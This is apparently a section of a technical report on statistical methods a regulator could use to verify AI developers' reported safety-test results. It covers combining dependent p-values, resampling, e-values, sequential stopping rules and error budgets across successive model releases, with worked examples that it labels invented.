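The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes between two kinds of shared error. It treats a short-term systematic error as a random quantity that stays the same for a limited period, for example until the next calibration. Inspectors can estimate its typical size from earlier periods and allow for it as a correlation. A long-term systematic error, or bias, stays constant throughout the period under analysis. Inspectors can estimate it by measuring standards, which are samples of known content, and sometimes correct their results for it. Outputs that human experts have already graded could serve as standards for an AI grader.

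Inspectors need data from several periods to estimate the short-term errors, because an error that affects every container in a period equally cannot be detected from that period's data alone. Burr and colleagues conclude that two periods with two containers each are too few, and consider five periods with ten containers each realistic. An AI regulator would likewise learn little about day-to-day changes in a grader from one large re-run, and should spread its pilot runs over several days.

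The IAEA also chooses its false-alarm probability before testing. It generally sets a low value, such as 1%, to limit the false anomalies it has to investigate. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, inspectors investigate the cause of any difference that exceeds the threshold.

*Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) studied an inspection with two tests. One used the D statistic, and the other compared the amount of material implied by the plant's records with the amount in stock. The tests were dependent because both used the operator's data. The operator's measurement errors pushed the two results in opposite directions, so the correlation was negative.

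They assumed that the parties had agreed on an overall false-alarm probability, which the inspectors could divide between the tests. For a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, the negative correlation made so little difference that inspectors could use the simpler formulas for independent tests. An AI regulator shouldn't assume it can do the same, since comparisons of several re-runs with the same report are positively correlated, often strongly.

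Avenhaus and Nakicenovic also considered replacing the two results with independent combinations of them. They rejected this because the combinations would have no physical meaning, while separate tests show inspectors where to start looking for an error, a loss or a theft.

In *Accountancy Verification*, a chapter of their book on verification, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) ask whether inspectors should use an operator's data at all, since the operator may have falsified them. An AI regulator can't verify a reported figure without using it. But if the regulator only wants to know whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit, it can compare its own re-runs with the limit. A lucky or unlucky run by the developer then doesn't affect the result.

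## Combined tests that remain valid under dependence

Suppose again that the five p-values used earlier (0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20) come from comparing five re-runs of one suite with a single report of the same size, so that every pair of checks has a correlation of one half. Under independence, Stouffer's test gave a combined p-value of 0.002 and Fisher's 0.010, low enough for a flag. (These p-values, like the other worked figures in this section, are invented.)

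Statisticians have developed many combined tests for dependent checks, mostly for use in genetics and medicine. Some require the regulator to calculate the correlations, others require item-level records that reproduce the dependence automatically, and others require no knowledge of the dependence. In general, the less the regulator knows about the dependence, the stronger the evidence it needs for a flag. None of these tests removes a shared shift, so the tolerance still has to cover it.

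### Correcting Stouffer's test

If the z-scores of checks i and j have correlation ρᵢⱼ, the variance of the sum of m z-scores is m plus twice the sum of the correlations over all pairs. The corrected test divides by the square root of this variance instead of √m:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)/√(m + 2 Σ ρᵢⱼ)

*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) calls this Strube's method. Five checks form ten pairs, so with correlations of one half, the variance of the summed z-scores is 5 + 2 × 10 × ½ = 15. The z-scores add up to 6.32, and dividing by √15 gives Z = 1.63 and a combined p-value of 0.052. At the 5% level, the regulator would no longer flag the report.

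This result is close to the threshold and depends on the correlation. The combined p-value would be 0.040 with a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, and 0.032 with a correlation of one third, as in the earlier case of an inconsistent grader. The regulator should therefore settle the correlation before the re-runs, and choose a high value if unsure.

It can also avoid estimating the correlations if it assumes that the z-scores are jointly normal. The standard deviation of their sum is at most m, which occurs when all the correlations equal one. Dividing the sum by m instead of the square root above therefore gives a test that is valid for any correlations. Here, Z = 1.26 and the p-value is 0.10.

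A popular shortcut estimates an "effective number" of independent tests from the correlations and uses it in place of m. For five checks with correlations of one half, one common formula gives an effective number of 4. Adjusting Stouffer's test this way gives a p-value of 0.006, which is far too small. Cinar and Viechtbauer tried four such formulas on simulated data for 30,910 genes, and none brought the false-alarm rates of Fisher's or Stouffer's test close enough to 5%.

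### Correcting Fisher's test

Dependence doesn't change the average of Fisher's statistic F, which is still 2m for accurate figures, but positive dependence increases its variance. In 1975, the statistician Brown proposed approximating F by a chi-square variable multiplied by a constant c, with c and the degrees of freedom f chosen to give the right average and variance:

Var(F) = 4m + 2 Σ Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ)

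c = Var(F)/4m and f = 8m²/Var(F)

The regulator then compares F/c with a chi-square distribution with f degrees of freedom. It still needs the covariances, for which Kost and McDermott fitted a formula in 2002. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, give it as:

Cov(−2 ln pᵢ, −2 ln pⱼ) ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³

With ρ = 0.5, each covariance is 1.81, so the variance of F is 20 + 20 × 1.81, or 56.2, compared with 20 if the checks were independent. This makes c equal to 2.81 and reduces the degrees of freedom from 10 to 3.56. Dividing the observed F of 23.1 by c gives 8.22, and the combined p-value is 0.063.

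The formula applies to one-sided p-values. Two-sided p-values have a covariance of only 0.98 at the same correlation, because a large difference in either direction gives a small p-value. When Cinar and Viechtbauer used the one-sided version of Brown's method on two-sided p-values, it performed worse.

In their simulations, the correct version had an average false-alarm rate of about 5%, and its rate varied less from gene to gene than that of any other method. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) also reports that Fisher's test gives too many false alarms when two tests are positively correlated, and that Brown's correction restores the 5% rate.

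Brown's approximation is less reliable at significance levels below 5%. Zhang and Wu show that its p-values are too small there, even if the variance is exactly right, because a scaled chi-square distribution doesn't match the extreme values of F closely enough. This matters to a regulator that divides an overall significance level of 5% among several combined tests and runs each at 0.5% or 1%. Zhang and Wu's own method also uses the skewness of F and how heavy its tails are, and in their simulations it was accurate down to at least one in a million.

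Simulation is a simpler alternative that works for any combined test. The regulator draws many sets of five normal z-scores with the right correlations, combines each set in the same way as the real one, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real result.

### Resampling with item-level records

With item-level records, the regulator doesn't have to know the correlations at all. Suppose that it has one re-run and wants to make several overlapping checks, such as one on the whole suite and one on the prompts about weapons. If the developer and the regulator ran the same model in the same way, the two outcomes for each prompt are interchangeable, and it is a matter of chance which one the developer got. The regulator can therefore generate results that would have been equally likely under the null hypothesis:

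1. Calculate a z-score for each check from the real data.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the developer's and the regulator's outcomes for that prompt.
3. Recalculate every check from the same swapped data, and record only the largest z-score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 9,999.
5. For each check, count how many of the recorded values are at least as large as its real z-score. Add one to this count and divide by 10,000 to get an adjusted p-value.

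The regulator flags any check with an adjusted p-value of 5% or less, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Statisticians associate this use of the largest statistic with Westfall and Young. With only one check, the procedure is the exact McNemar test, because swapping a prompt's two outcomes has an effect only when they differ.

In the earlier example, 24 prompts changed outcome, 19 of them from safe to harmful. Suppose ten of the 24 concern weapons, and nine of those ten changed from safe to harmful. The z-scores are (19 − 5)/√24 = 2.86 for the whole suite and (9 − 1)/√10 = 2.53 for weapons. With so few changes, one can calculate the probabilities exactly instead of tossing coins. The larger of the two z-scores reaches 2.86 in 0.41% of possible swaps and 2.53 in 1.3%, so the adjusted p-values are 0.0041 and 0.013. Bonferroni's method would give 0.0066 and 0.021.

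The difference arises because each swap moves everything about a prompt together. Swapping a weapons prompt changes both checks, as it would in a real run, so the resampled z-scores automatically have the right dependence. Geneticists do the same when they shuffle disease labels among the people in a study but leave each person's genes intact.

This form of resampling assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the two outcomes for a prompt leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The assumption fails if the developer and regulator used different graders, or if the developer reported an average of several runs while the regulator ran the suite once, because an average varies less. It also fails if the regulator wants to tolerate a small harmless shift, since the shift makes the regulator's outcomes slightly worse than the developer's, and this method tests only for a difference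 of zero.

The regulator has to swap the outcomes of near-duplicate prompts as a group. If the suite contains five wordings of each request, one coin toss per request should decide whether to swap all five outcomes or none.

A disturbance that affects a whole run, such as a slow server, is harder to handle because it makes the run the independent unit. With one report and five re-runs, there are only six ways to choose which run was the developer's. Even if the developer's count of harmful answers is the lowest of the six, the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. The regulator would need 19 re-runs before a lowest count could give a p-value of 0.05. But this test needs no assumption about how prompts vary or depend on each other within a run.

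### Rules for unknown dependence

Sometimes the regulator has only the p-values and can't estimate how dependent they are. For example, the contractors may have used overlapping prompts that they can't share, or the same AI grader with unknown errors. Bonferroni's method is still valid and gives a combined p-value of 0.20 for the five p-values, but it uses only the smallest one.

Averaging the p-values would use all of them, but the average isn't a valid p-value. Suppose there are two checks. When the first p-value, P, is 0.10 or less, the second is 0.10 − P, and otherwise the two are equal. Each is a valid p-value by itself, but their average is 0.05 whenever P is 0.10 or less, so a regulator that used the average at the 5% level would flag 10% of honest reports. Real checks are unlikely to behave like this, but a regulator that knows nothing about the dependence can't rule it out.

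Twice the mean of the p-values is a valid p-value for any number of checks and any dependence between them. Vovk and Wang (2012) trace this result to Rüschendorf in *Combining p-values via averaging*. The doubled mean is 5% or less when the mean is 2.5% or less, an event with some probability q. A p-value has the lowest possible average over that event if the event contains exactly its smallest values, which are spread evenly from 0 to q and average q/2. So each p-value averages at least q/2 over the event, and so does the mean of all of them. Since the mean is at most 2.5% whenever the event occurs, q/2 is at most 2.5% and q is at most 5%.

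The same argument works with logarithms. Over an event with probability q, ln p averages at least ln q − 1, so the regulator can also get a valid combined p-value by multiplying the geometric mean by e (about 2.72). For the five p-values, twice the arithmetic mean is 0.23 and e times the geometric mean is 0.27.

Both are larger than Bonferroni's 0.20, so averaging doesn't help here. It does better when the checks nearly repeat one another. If all five p-values were 0.02, twice the mean would be 0.04 and Bonferroni's method would give 0.10. In Vovk and Wang's simulations, the arithmetic and geometric means had more power when the tests used heavily overlapping data, and Bonferroni's method was best when the tests were almost independent. Vovk and Wang also allow weights, for instance to give larger re-runs more influence. The arithmetic mean's factor stays at 2 unless one check has more than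 half the total weight.

A regulator can sometimes rule out the worst kinds of dependence without knowing the correlations. Statisticians have proved that Simes's test remains valid for one-sided tests if the z-scores are jointly normal and no pair has a negative correlation. Five re-runs compared with one report approximately meet this condition, and Simes's test gives a combined p-value of 0.17.

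Equal-sized re-runs against one report are also exchangeable, because under the null hypothesis their p-values are equally likely to come in any order. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a rule for this case, one version of which doubles the smallest running average of the p-values instead of the final one. If the five re-runs happened in the order listed, the smallest running average is the first, 0.04, and the combined p-value is 0.08. In the reverse order, the smallest is the last, and the combined p-value is 0.23. The rule is valid if the regulator keeps the re-runs in the order they took place, but a developer might reasonably object to a decision that depends on which re-run came first.

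### The harmonic mean and Cauchy tests

Two newer tests, the harmonic mean test (Wilson, 2019) and the Cauchy combination test (Liu and Xie, 2020), seem to avoid most of this loss of power. Researchers often describe both as robust to dependence.

The Cauchy test converts each p-value into tan((½ − p)π), takes the average T, and converts it back:

combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

For the five p-values, the converted values are 7.92, 3.89, 3.08, 1.96 and 1.38. Their average is 3.65, which gives a combined p-value of 0.085. The harmonic mean, which is 5 divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the p-values, also happens to be 0.085.

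The Cauchy test is exact when the checks are independent and when all the p-values are identical. If a figure is accurate, each converted value has a standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. The average of independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as a single one. If the p-values are identical, the converted values are too, so their average equals each of them and has the same distribution.

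Between these cases, the guarantee is only approximate. As the threshold for a flag approaches zero, the ratio of the actual false-alarm rate to the intended one approaches a limit of at most one. At very strict thresholds, a flag almost always comes from one tiny p-value, so dependence between the checks hardly matters. According to *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025), earlier proofs of this guarantee require that extremely small p-values rarely occur together. Normal z-scores meet this condition if no two are perfectly correlated.

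But under the same condition, these tests become equivalent to Bonferroni's method as the threshold shrinks, so they offer no real gain in power. They can beat it at very strict thresholds only when extreme results tend to occur together. So for z-scores like those from the five re-runs, the proofs cover only very strict thresholds, where the regulator could just as well use Bonferroni's method. The Cauchy test's apparent advantage, 0.085 against 0.20, is at ordinary p-values, where the proofs don't apply.

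Ota (2026), in *Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test*, studies the test at ordinary thresholds such as 5%. In his model, one shared source of normal noise affects all the checks equally, which is the same structure that a single reported figure creates. Even weak dependence can distort the test when the number of checks is very large. In his simulations with 20,000 and 80,000 p-values, correlations of only about 0.10 and 0.07, respectively, were enough to raise the false-alarm rate above 15% at a nominal 5%.

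Ota keeps the same statistic but corrects the threshold, which reduced the false-alarm rate in those simulations to at most about 7.5%. The correction estimates the correlation from the spread of the p-values, so it would help little with only five p-values. The 15% figure doesn't apply to five re-runs either. A regulator that wants to use the Cauchy test with a few checks and known correlations should find the test's actual false-alarm rate by simulation.

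The Cauchy test's results on count data are also mixed. Alsulami and Liverani (2025), in *Evaluating the Cauchy Combination Test for Count Data*, simulated counts from a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than the binomial. The test's false-alarm rate could depend on the number of p-values and on a parameter of the count distribution, even when the counts were independent or weakly dependent. Both the form and the strength of the dependence mattered. Failure counts in a safety test may behave differently, but a regulator can't assume that the Cauchy test will be accurate for them.

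The harmonic mean can be made valid under any dependence by using a larger multiplier. The argument used for the arithmetic mean fails here because 1/p has no finite average near zero. The multiplier also grows with the number of checks. For five checks, it is 2.21 × ln 5 by Vovk and Wang's calculation, or about 3.6, which raises the combined p-value from 0.085 to 0.30. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) classifies Wilson's original test as valid only under particular kinds of dependence.

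### Averaging e-values

An e-value also measures evidence against the null hypothesis. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against the report. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the e-value reaches 20 is at most 1/20, because a non-negative quantity that reached 20 more often would have an expected value above one. A regulator that flags reports with e-values of 20 or more therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

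The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) describes averaging as the best way to combine dependent e-values into one. Multiplying e-values generally gives stronger evidence, but the product of dependent e-values may have an expected value above one.

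A likelihood ratio is a natural e-value. Suppose the regulator decides in advance to test for an understatement that would shift each z-score by 2. The e-value for each check is then exp(2z − 2), and the five values are 4.5, 2.2, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.7. Their average is 2.1, far below the 20 needed for a flag. If the checks had been independent, the regulator could have multiplied the e-values to get 14, which is still too low.

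The regulator can also convert existing p-values to e-values. *E-values* (2019) uses the formula κp^(κ−1), where the regulator chooses κ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With κ = ½, the five p-values become 2.5, 1.8, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, which average 1.7. The conversion loses a lot of information, since a single p-value would have to be about 0.0006 to give an e-value of 20. Converting is mainly useful when some contractors send p-values and others send e-values.

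The same 2023 paper includes more powerful rules that use a random number in the decision. These rules keep the promised false-alarm rate, but a regulator would struggle to defend a flag that a different random number would have prevented. For a single set of re-runs, averaged e-values have few advantages over p-values. Their main advantage is that a regulator can keep adding evidence over time, which the next section covers.

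### The tests compared

The table gives the combined p-value from each test for two sets of results, with a correlation of one half in both. The first set is the five re-runs. In the second, one check has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.50.

| Test | What the regulator has to know or assume | Five weak results | One strong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Stouffer | Correlations | 0.052 | 0.21 |
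| Brown | Correlations | 0.063 | 0.11 |
| Cauchy | No general guarantee at 5% | 0.085 | 0.005 |
| Average z-score | Jointly normal z-scores | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Simes | Jointly normal z-scores, no negative correlations | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Bonferroni | Nothing | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | Nothing | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| e times the geometric mean | Nothing | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Harmonic mean times 3.6 | Nothing | 0.30 | 0.018 |
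| Average likelihood ratio (1 divided by the e-value) | Size of error to test for, normal z-scores | 0.49 | 0.08 |

No test flags the five re-runs at the 5% level. The tests would rank very differently if one result were strong. Bonferroni's method would then flag the report, while the corrected Stouffer test would not come close to flagging it. As with independent checks, the best test depends on the kind of error, so knowing the correlations doesn't guarantee more power.

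### Pooling the re-runs

If the five re-runs repeat the same procedure, the regulator can average their results and compare that average with the reported result in a single test, as in the example of the developer's lucky run. It doesn't need to combine five tests.

When the re-runs are equal in size and the variance is the same on both sides, the pooled comparison gives exactly the same result as the corrected Stouffer test. Each check measures the difference between one re-run and the report, so the five differences add up to five times the gap between the average re-run and the report. Dividing either the sum or the gap by its own standard error gives Z = 1.63. The pooled comparison does not require calculating correlations separately, because the report's noise enters the standard error only once.

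Pooling is better when the re-runs differ in size. Suppose the report is based on 500 answers and the two re-runs on 100 and 2,000, all with the same variance per answer. If the true error is large enough for the pooled comparison to have 80% power at the 5% level, the corrected Stouffer test with equal weights has only 70% power. The Stouffer test would have almost 80% power if the regulator left out the small re-run. The best weights would recover the lost power, but pooling the answers does this automatically.

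A pooled comparison also produces an estimate, expressed as a number of harmful answers or in percentage points. The regulator can subtract the tolerance from this estimate, and the developer can respond to it more easily than to a combined p-value.

Before pooling its re-runs, the regulator should check that they differ by no more than chance would explain. If one is far from the others, the contractor may have used the wrong settings, and the average would hide this. Pooling is also unsuitable for results that measure different things. If the developer has understated harmful answers about weapons but correctly reported those about fraud, a total over both topics dilutes the error, and separate checks may be more likely to find it.

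### Choosing the test in advance

The table below matches the tests to the data that the regulator expects to have.

| Data available | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Several re-runs of one suite under the same procedure | One comparison of the pooled re-runs with the report |
| Item-level records for several different checks, no tolerance | Resampling of the largest z-score |
| Item-level records and a tolerance, or totals with correlations known from the design | Corrected Stouffer if one cause probably affects every check, Brown if the errors may be uneven |
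| p-values with unknown dependence | Bonferroni, or twice the arithmetic mean if the checks nearly repeat one another |
| Checks that will continue over several releases | E-values |

The regulator should choose one test and record it, along with any correlations, weights and tolerance, before the re-runs. If it ran both the corrected Stouffer test and Bonferroni's method at 5% and used whichever gave the smaller p-value, it would flag between 5% and 9% of honest reports in the design with five re-runs. Changing the correlation afterwards would be just as bad, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 would turn the corrected Stouffer p-value of 0.052 into a flag.

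Hommel calculated the correction that such a choice requires for one family of rules. A regulator can multiply the kth smallest of m p-values by m/k and get a valid result under any dependence, as long as it fixes k in advance. With k = 3, the five p-values give 5/3 × 0.10, or 0.17. If the regulator instead picks the k that gives the smallest result, it must also multiply by 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⅕, or 2.28, which raises the combined p-value to 0.38.

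A combined test usually loses less power if the regulator knows the dependence or can reproduce it. Zhang and Wu's "omnibus" test calculates several weighted versions of Fisher's test, takes the smallest p-value, and works out how often a minimum that small would occur if the reported figures were accurate. A regulator with item-level records can do the same by resampling. It applies all its candidate tests to every swapped dataset, records the smallest p-value each time, and compares the smallest p-value from the real data with these. The false-alarm rate then stays at 5% even though the regulator always uses the test that looks worst for the developer.

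## Checking in stages and over successive releases

A regulator can save money by re-running 100 prompts first and adding more only if the result looks doubtful. If most reports are accurate, most re-runs will then end early. But looking at the results several times gives an honest report several chances to fail, and so does checking every new model a developer releases. (The worked figures about re-runs and releases in this section are invented.)

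### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the size of the re-run did not depend on its results. Suppose the regulator tests up to five batches of 100 prompts, recalculates the p-value after each batch, and flags the report as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. If the early batches look bad by chance, the regulator stops without running the later batches, which might have corrected the impression.

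In the classical calculation of the statisticians Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, five looks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of about 14%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the rates for equally spaced looks, and the stricter thresholds that would bring them back to 5%:

| Number of looks | False-alarm rate with a 5% threshold at each look | Threshold at each look for an overall rate of 5% |
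|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With unlimited looks, the false-alarm rate approaches 100%. These figures are for two-sided tests. A one-sided test gives about 13% for five looks.

People often make this mistake in good faith. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often see adding participants after a disappointing result as a legitimate way to increase power. In 33 of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, researchers had analysed the results before the end, but most had no rule for when to stop.

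### Planning the looks in advance

A group-sequential test fixes the number of looks at the data beforehand and sets a stricter threshold for each look than a single test would use. The right-hand column of the table shows Pocock's version, which uses the same threshold every time. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks and a threshold of 1.58%. The last p-value was below 5% but above the threshold, so he called the difference between the combinations interesting but inconclusive.

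O'Brien and Fleming's version is very strict at first and relaxes later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the z-score threshold as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. With five looks and a two-sided rate of 5%, the z-score has to reach 4.56 at the first look but only 2.04 at the last. This suits a regulator that wants to stop early only for a blatant error, because the earlier looks barely reduce the power of the final test.

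The regulator can also decide in advance how quickly it will use up its allowed chance of a false alarm, rather than fixing a schedule of looks at the data. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, it can then change the number and timing of the looks during the study. It still has to plan a maximum size for the study, which is difficult if it doesn't know how much access or money it will have.

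### A test that allows stopping at any time

With e-values, the regulator does not need a schedule. It can treat the test as a series of bets against the report, starting with evidence of 1. If the regulator's and developer's runs give the same outcome on a prompt, the evidence does not change. If only the regulator's run gives a harmful answer, the regulator multiplies the evidence by 1.5. If only the developer's run does, the regulator multiplies it by 0.5.

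Under the null hypothesis, a change is equally likely in either direction, as in McNemar's test. The average multiplier is then ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. In the earlier example, 19 prompts changed from safe to harmful and 5 changed the other way:

1.5¹⁹ × 0.5⁵ = 69

This is well above 20, the e-value threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality shows that the same threshold holds for repeated looks. If Eₜ is the evidence after t prompts, it starts at 1, and no bet is favourable on average under the null hypothesis, then:

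P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the regulator stops the first time the evidence reaches 20. No stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average, so the evidence at that point is still an e-value, which reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. This limit covers the whole re-run, however long it lasts, so the regulator can check the evidence after each prompt, stop at any time, or extend a re-run it had planned to end.

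The regulator could therefore have flagged this report before finishing all 500 prompts. Sixteen changes from safe to harmful and 5 in the other direction would already give 20.5. The regulator needs at least eight changes to flag a report, and eight are enough only if all are from safe to harmful. A first batch of 100 prompts will rarely contain that many, so it can reveal only very large errors.

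### The price of flexibility

Suppose the true rate of harmful responses is 6% instead of the reported 3%, 4.8% of prompts change outcome, and 81% of those changes are from safe to harmful. The exact McNemar test at the 5% level, run once after 24 changes (about 500 prompts), has 93% power. The betting test, run for at most 24 changes, has 88% power but needs about 15 changes on average, or 310 prompts.

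The betting test gives weaker evidence than the exact McNemar test from the same data. Its p-value is 1 divided by the highest evidence reached, and it remains valid whenever checking stops. For evidence of 69, the p-value is 0.014, compared with 0.0033 from the McNemar test. With a Bonferroni correction for ten checks, the betting test's evidence threshold rises from 20 to 200, so it would no longer flag the report, but the McNemar test still would.

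In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) compared the methods in simulated drug trials with 20 looks at the data. Methods that did not correct for repeated looks wrongly found a benefit 13–15% of the time. Of the methods that kept to the planned error rate, a group-sequential test had 86.1% power and an e-value test had 72.3%. The e-value test had the advantage when the researchers monitored the results continuously. They recommend group-sequential tests when the looks are fixed and e-values when unplanned looks are likely. A regulator with two planned batches should probably use a group-sequential test.

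In practice, a test that allows continuous monitoring may separate models almost as well as an ordinary test applied once. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Five pairs were too close to separate with the continuous-monitoring test, compared with four for the ordinary test.

The best size for the bet depends on the share of changes that are from safe to harmful. Multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 work best when that share is three quarters. If it is below about 63%, they tend to shrink the evidence even though the report is wrong. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the regulator could detect a smaller imbalance, but more slowly. The regulator can also adjust its bets as it learns, provided it sets each one before seeing its outcome.

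### When the bets stop being fair

The regulator should make only one bet for each group of near-duplicate prompts, because related prompts are not independent even when put in random order. In the earlier worst case, with four requests that got worse and one that got better, the evidence is then 1.5⁴ × 0.5, or 2.5, instead of 69. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI models understand financial charts, takes this approach by calculating its evidence from whole episodes.

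The regulator should also use new prompts for each extension. If it runs the same prompts again, it has to compare the new answers with the same developer answers as before. After the first re-run, it knows where the developer was probably lucky, so further bets on those prompts are no longer fair.

If the regulator allows a tolerance of one percentage point for the shift, it needs a different bet. It can draw each prompt at random from the suite and multiply the evidence by 1.495 for a new harmful answer, 0.495 for one that disappeared, and 0.995 for a prompt that didn't change. The average multiplier is then at most 1 if the true shift is within the tolerance. The evidence in the example falls to only 5.7, mainly because each of the 476 unchanged prompts now counts slightly in the developer's favour.

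Checking a report close to the tolerance may never produce a clear result. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tested whether the difference in a model's decisions between two groups of people exceeded a tolerance. Audits of models near the tolerance often ended without a conclusion. The study's stopping thresholds are practical choices that don't guarantee an error rate, so a regulator that has promised developers such a guarantee shouldn't copy them.

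Stopping early without a flag never causes a false alarm, but it doesn't confirm the report. Confirming it requires an equivalence test, which the regulator can run as a second series of bets on the same prompts, stopping when either series reaches 20.

### Choosing the next prompt during the test

A regulator that finds several discrepancies on weapons prompts may want to try more such prompts next. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* studies this kind of search, in which the auditor chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The null hypothesis is that the model reaches a target score on every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs.

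The researchers simulated models that were weak in chemistry, using 448 science questions, a limit of 250 answers and 100 repetitions of each setting. The adaptive auditor retrained a small model after every answer to predict where the next failure would be. It found the weakness more often than auditors that sampled evenly across subjects or used a predictor trained beforehand. An auditor given the weak subject in advance needed only 15–25 answers. None of the methods reported a weakness when there was none.

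The adaptive auditor also did best on 2,268 judgments that a language model had made about clinical notes. The judgments were 88% accurate overall, but accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% between categories, and the auditor learned to concentrate on the least accurate ones. The best version of the test adjusted its bets to the observed failure rate and allowed for a period of searching before the first failures appeared.

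The less capable auditors often passed models that had a serious weakness. They were right that their own search had found nothing, but a reader could easily take their conclusion as proof of safety.

These tests measure a model against a target, but a regulator could also choose prompts adaptively when it compares a re-run with a report. It can move to a topic where the two runs have disagreed, because under the null hypothesis the next change is still equally likely to be from safe to harmful or from harmful to safe. But it must not use the developer's outcomes to choose prompts. If it tested only prompts the developer had recorded as safe, every change would be from safe to harmful, and the evidence against the report could only grow.

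### Several suites at once

A regulator may run sequential tests on several suites in parallel and want to stop as soon as there is enough evidence that at least one report is wrong. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways to combine the evidence from k streams. The Bonferroni test flags a problem when the evidence from any one stream reaches k/α. The others do so when the average across streams, the product, or half the average plus half the product (the "balanced" test) reaches 1/α.

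Suppose five suites each give evidence of 2.5. The average is 2.5, the product is 98 and the balanced value is 50, so the product and balanced tests flag at the 5% level. If one suite instead gives 250 and the other four give 0.3 each, the average is 50, the product is 2 and the balanced value is 26, so all the tests except the product test flag.

Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams, with 1,000 repetitions and a false-alarm rate of 1%. When 75% of the streams had a problem, the product and balanced tests were fastest and typically stopped within 50 steps. When 30% had a problem, all four tests took about the same time. When only a few did, the product test had not stopped after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was about as fast as Bonferroni. The same pattern appeared when they tested a medical AI model on ten groups of images. The balanced test therefore seems a good default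 if the regulator doesn't know how many reports are wrong.

However, the product and balanced tests require independent streams. If the regulator grades each new answer for both harmfulness and needless refusal, and bets on both, it should average the evidence instead. Averaging is safe as long as each bet is fair given everything the regulator has already seen in all the streams. Re-runs of the same prompts, all compared with one report, fail even this condition if the regulator uses one re-run to decide when to stop another.

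### A budget for successive releases

Ville's inequality controls the error rate for one report, however often the regulator looks at it, but not across multiple reports. If a developer publishes twelve honest reports a year and the regulator tests each at 5%, the probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

The table compares three ways to set the thresholds. Power is calculated for a comparison of totals on 500 prompts when the reported rate is 3% and the true rate is 6%. The false-alarm rates assume independent tests.

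| Rule | Threshold for first and twelfth release | Power for first and twelfth release | Honest year has a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every release | 5% and 5% | 74% and 74% | 46% |
| 5% a year, divided equally | 0.42% and 0.42% | 36% and 36% | 4.9% |
| 5% for all time, with shrinking shares | 3.0% and 0.02% | 66% and 11% | 4.7% in the first year |

The last rule gives the kth release a share proportional to 1/k², so the shares add up to 5% even if the releases never end. An honest developer's chance of ever being flagged therefore stays at or below 5%, but after a few years the regulator has almost no power to detect misreporting. A yearly budget preserves that power, but gives an honest developer about a 40% chance of at least one flag in ten years. The regulator should reserve most of the yearly budget for major models so that minor releases can't use it up.

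"Online" error control sets each test's threshold using the results so far. One form recycles the error budget, as the fallback procedure does, by passing a test's share to later tests when its null hypothesis is rejected. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) designed such methods for updates to medical AI, where rejecting the null hypothesis means approving an update. Their methods approved substantially more beneficial updates than earlier approaches while still controlling the error rate. In verification, rejection means flagging a report, so if most reports are accurate, the regulator will rarely flag one and there will be little of the budget to recycle.

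Other online methods control the false discovery rate and restore some of the error budget after each rejection. They don't help much here either, because for a consistently honest developer the false discovery rate equals the overall false-alarm rate.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a betting test with the same multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 to decide whether an AI agent should keep a change to its own instructions. A small comparison set this test against the usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score on a small set of questions. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule kept 13–21 changes per run, of which 72–100% brought no improvement in a later check. The betting test kept fewer than one change per run.

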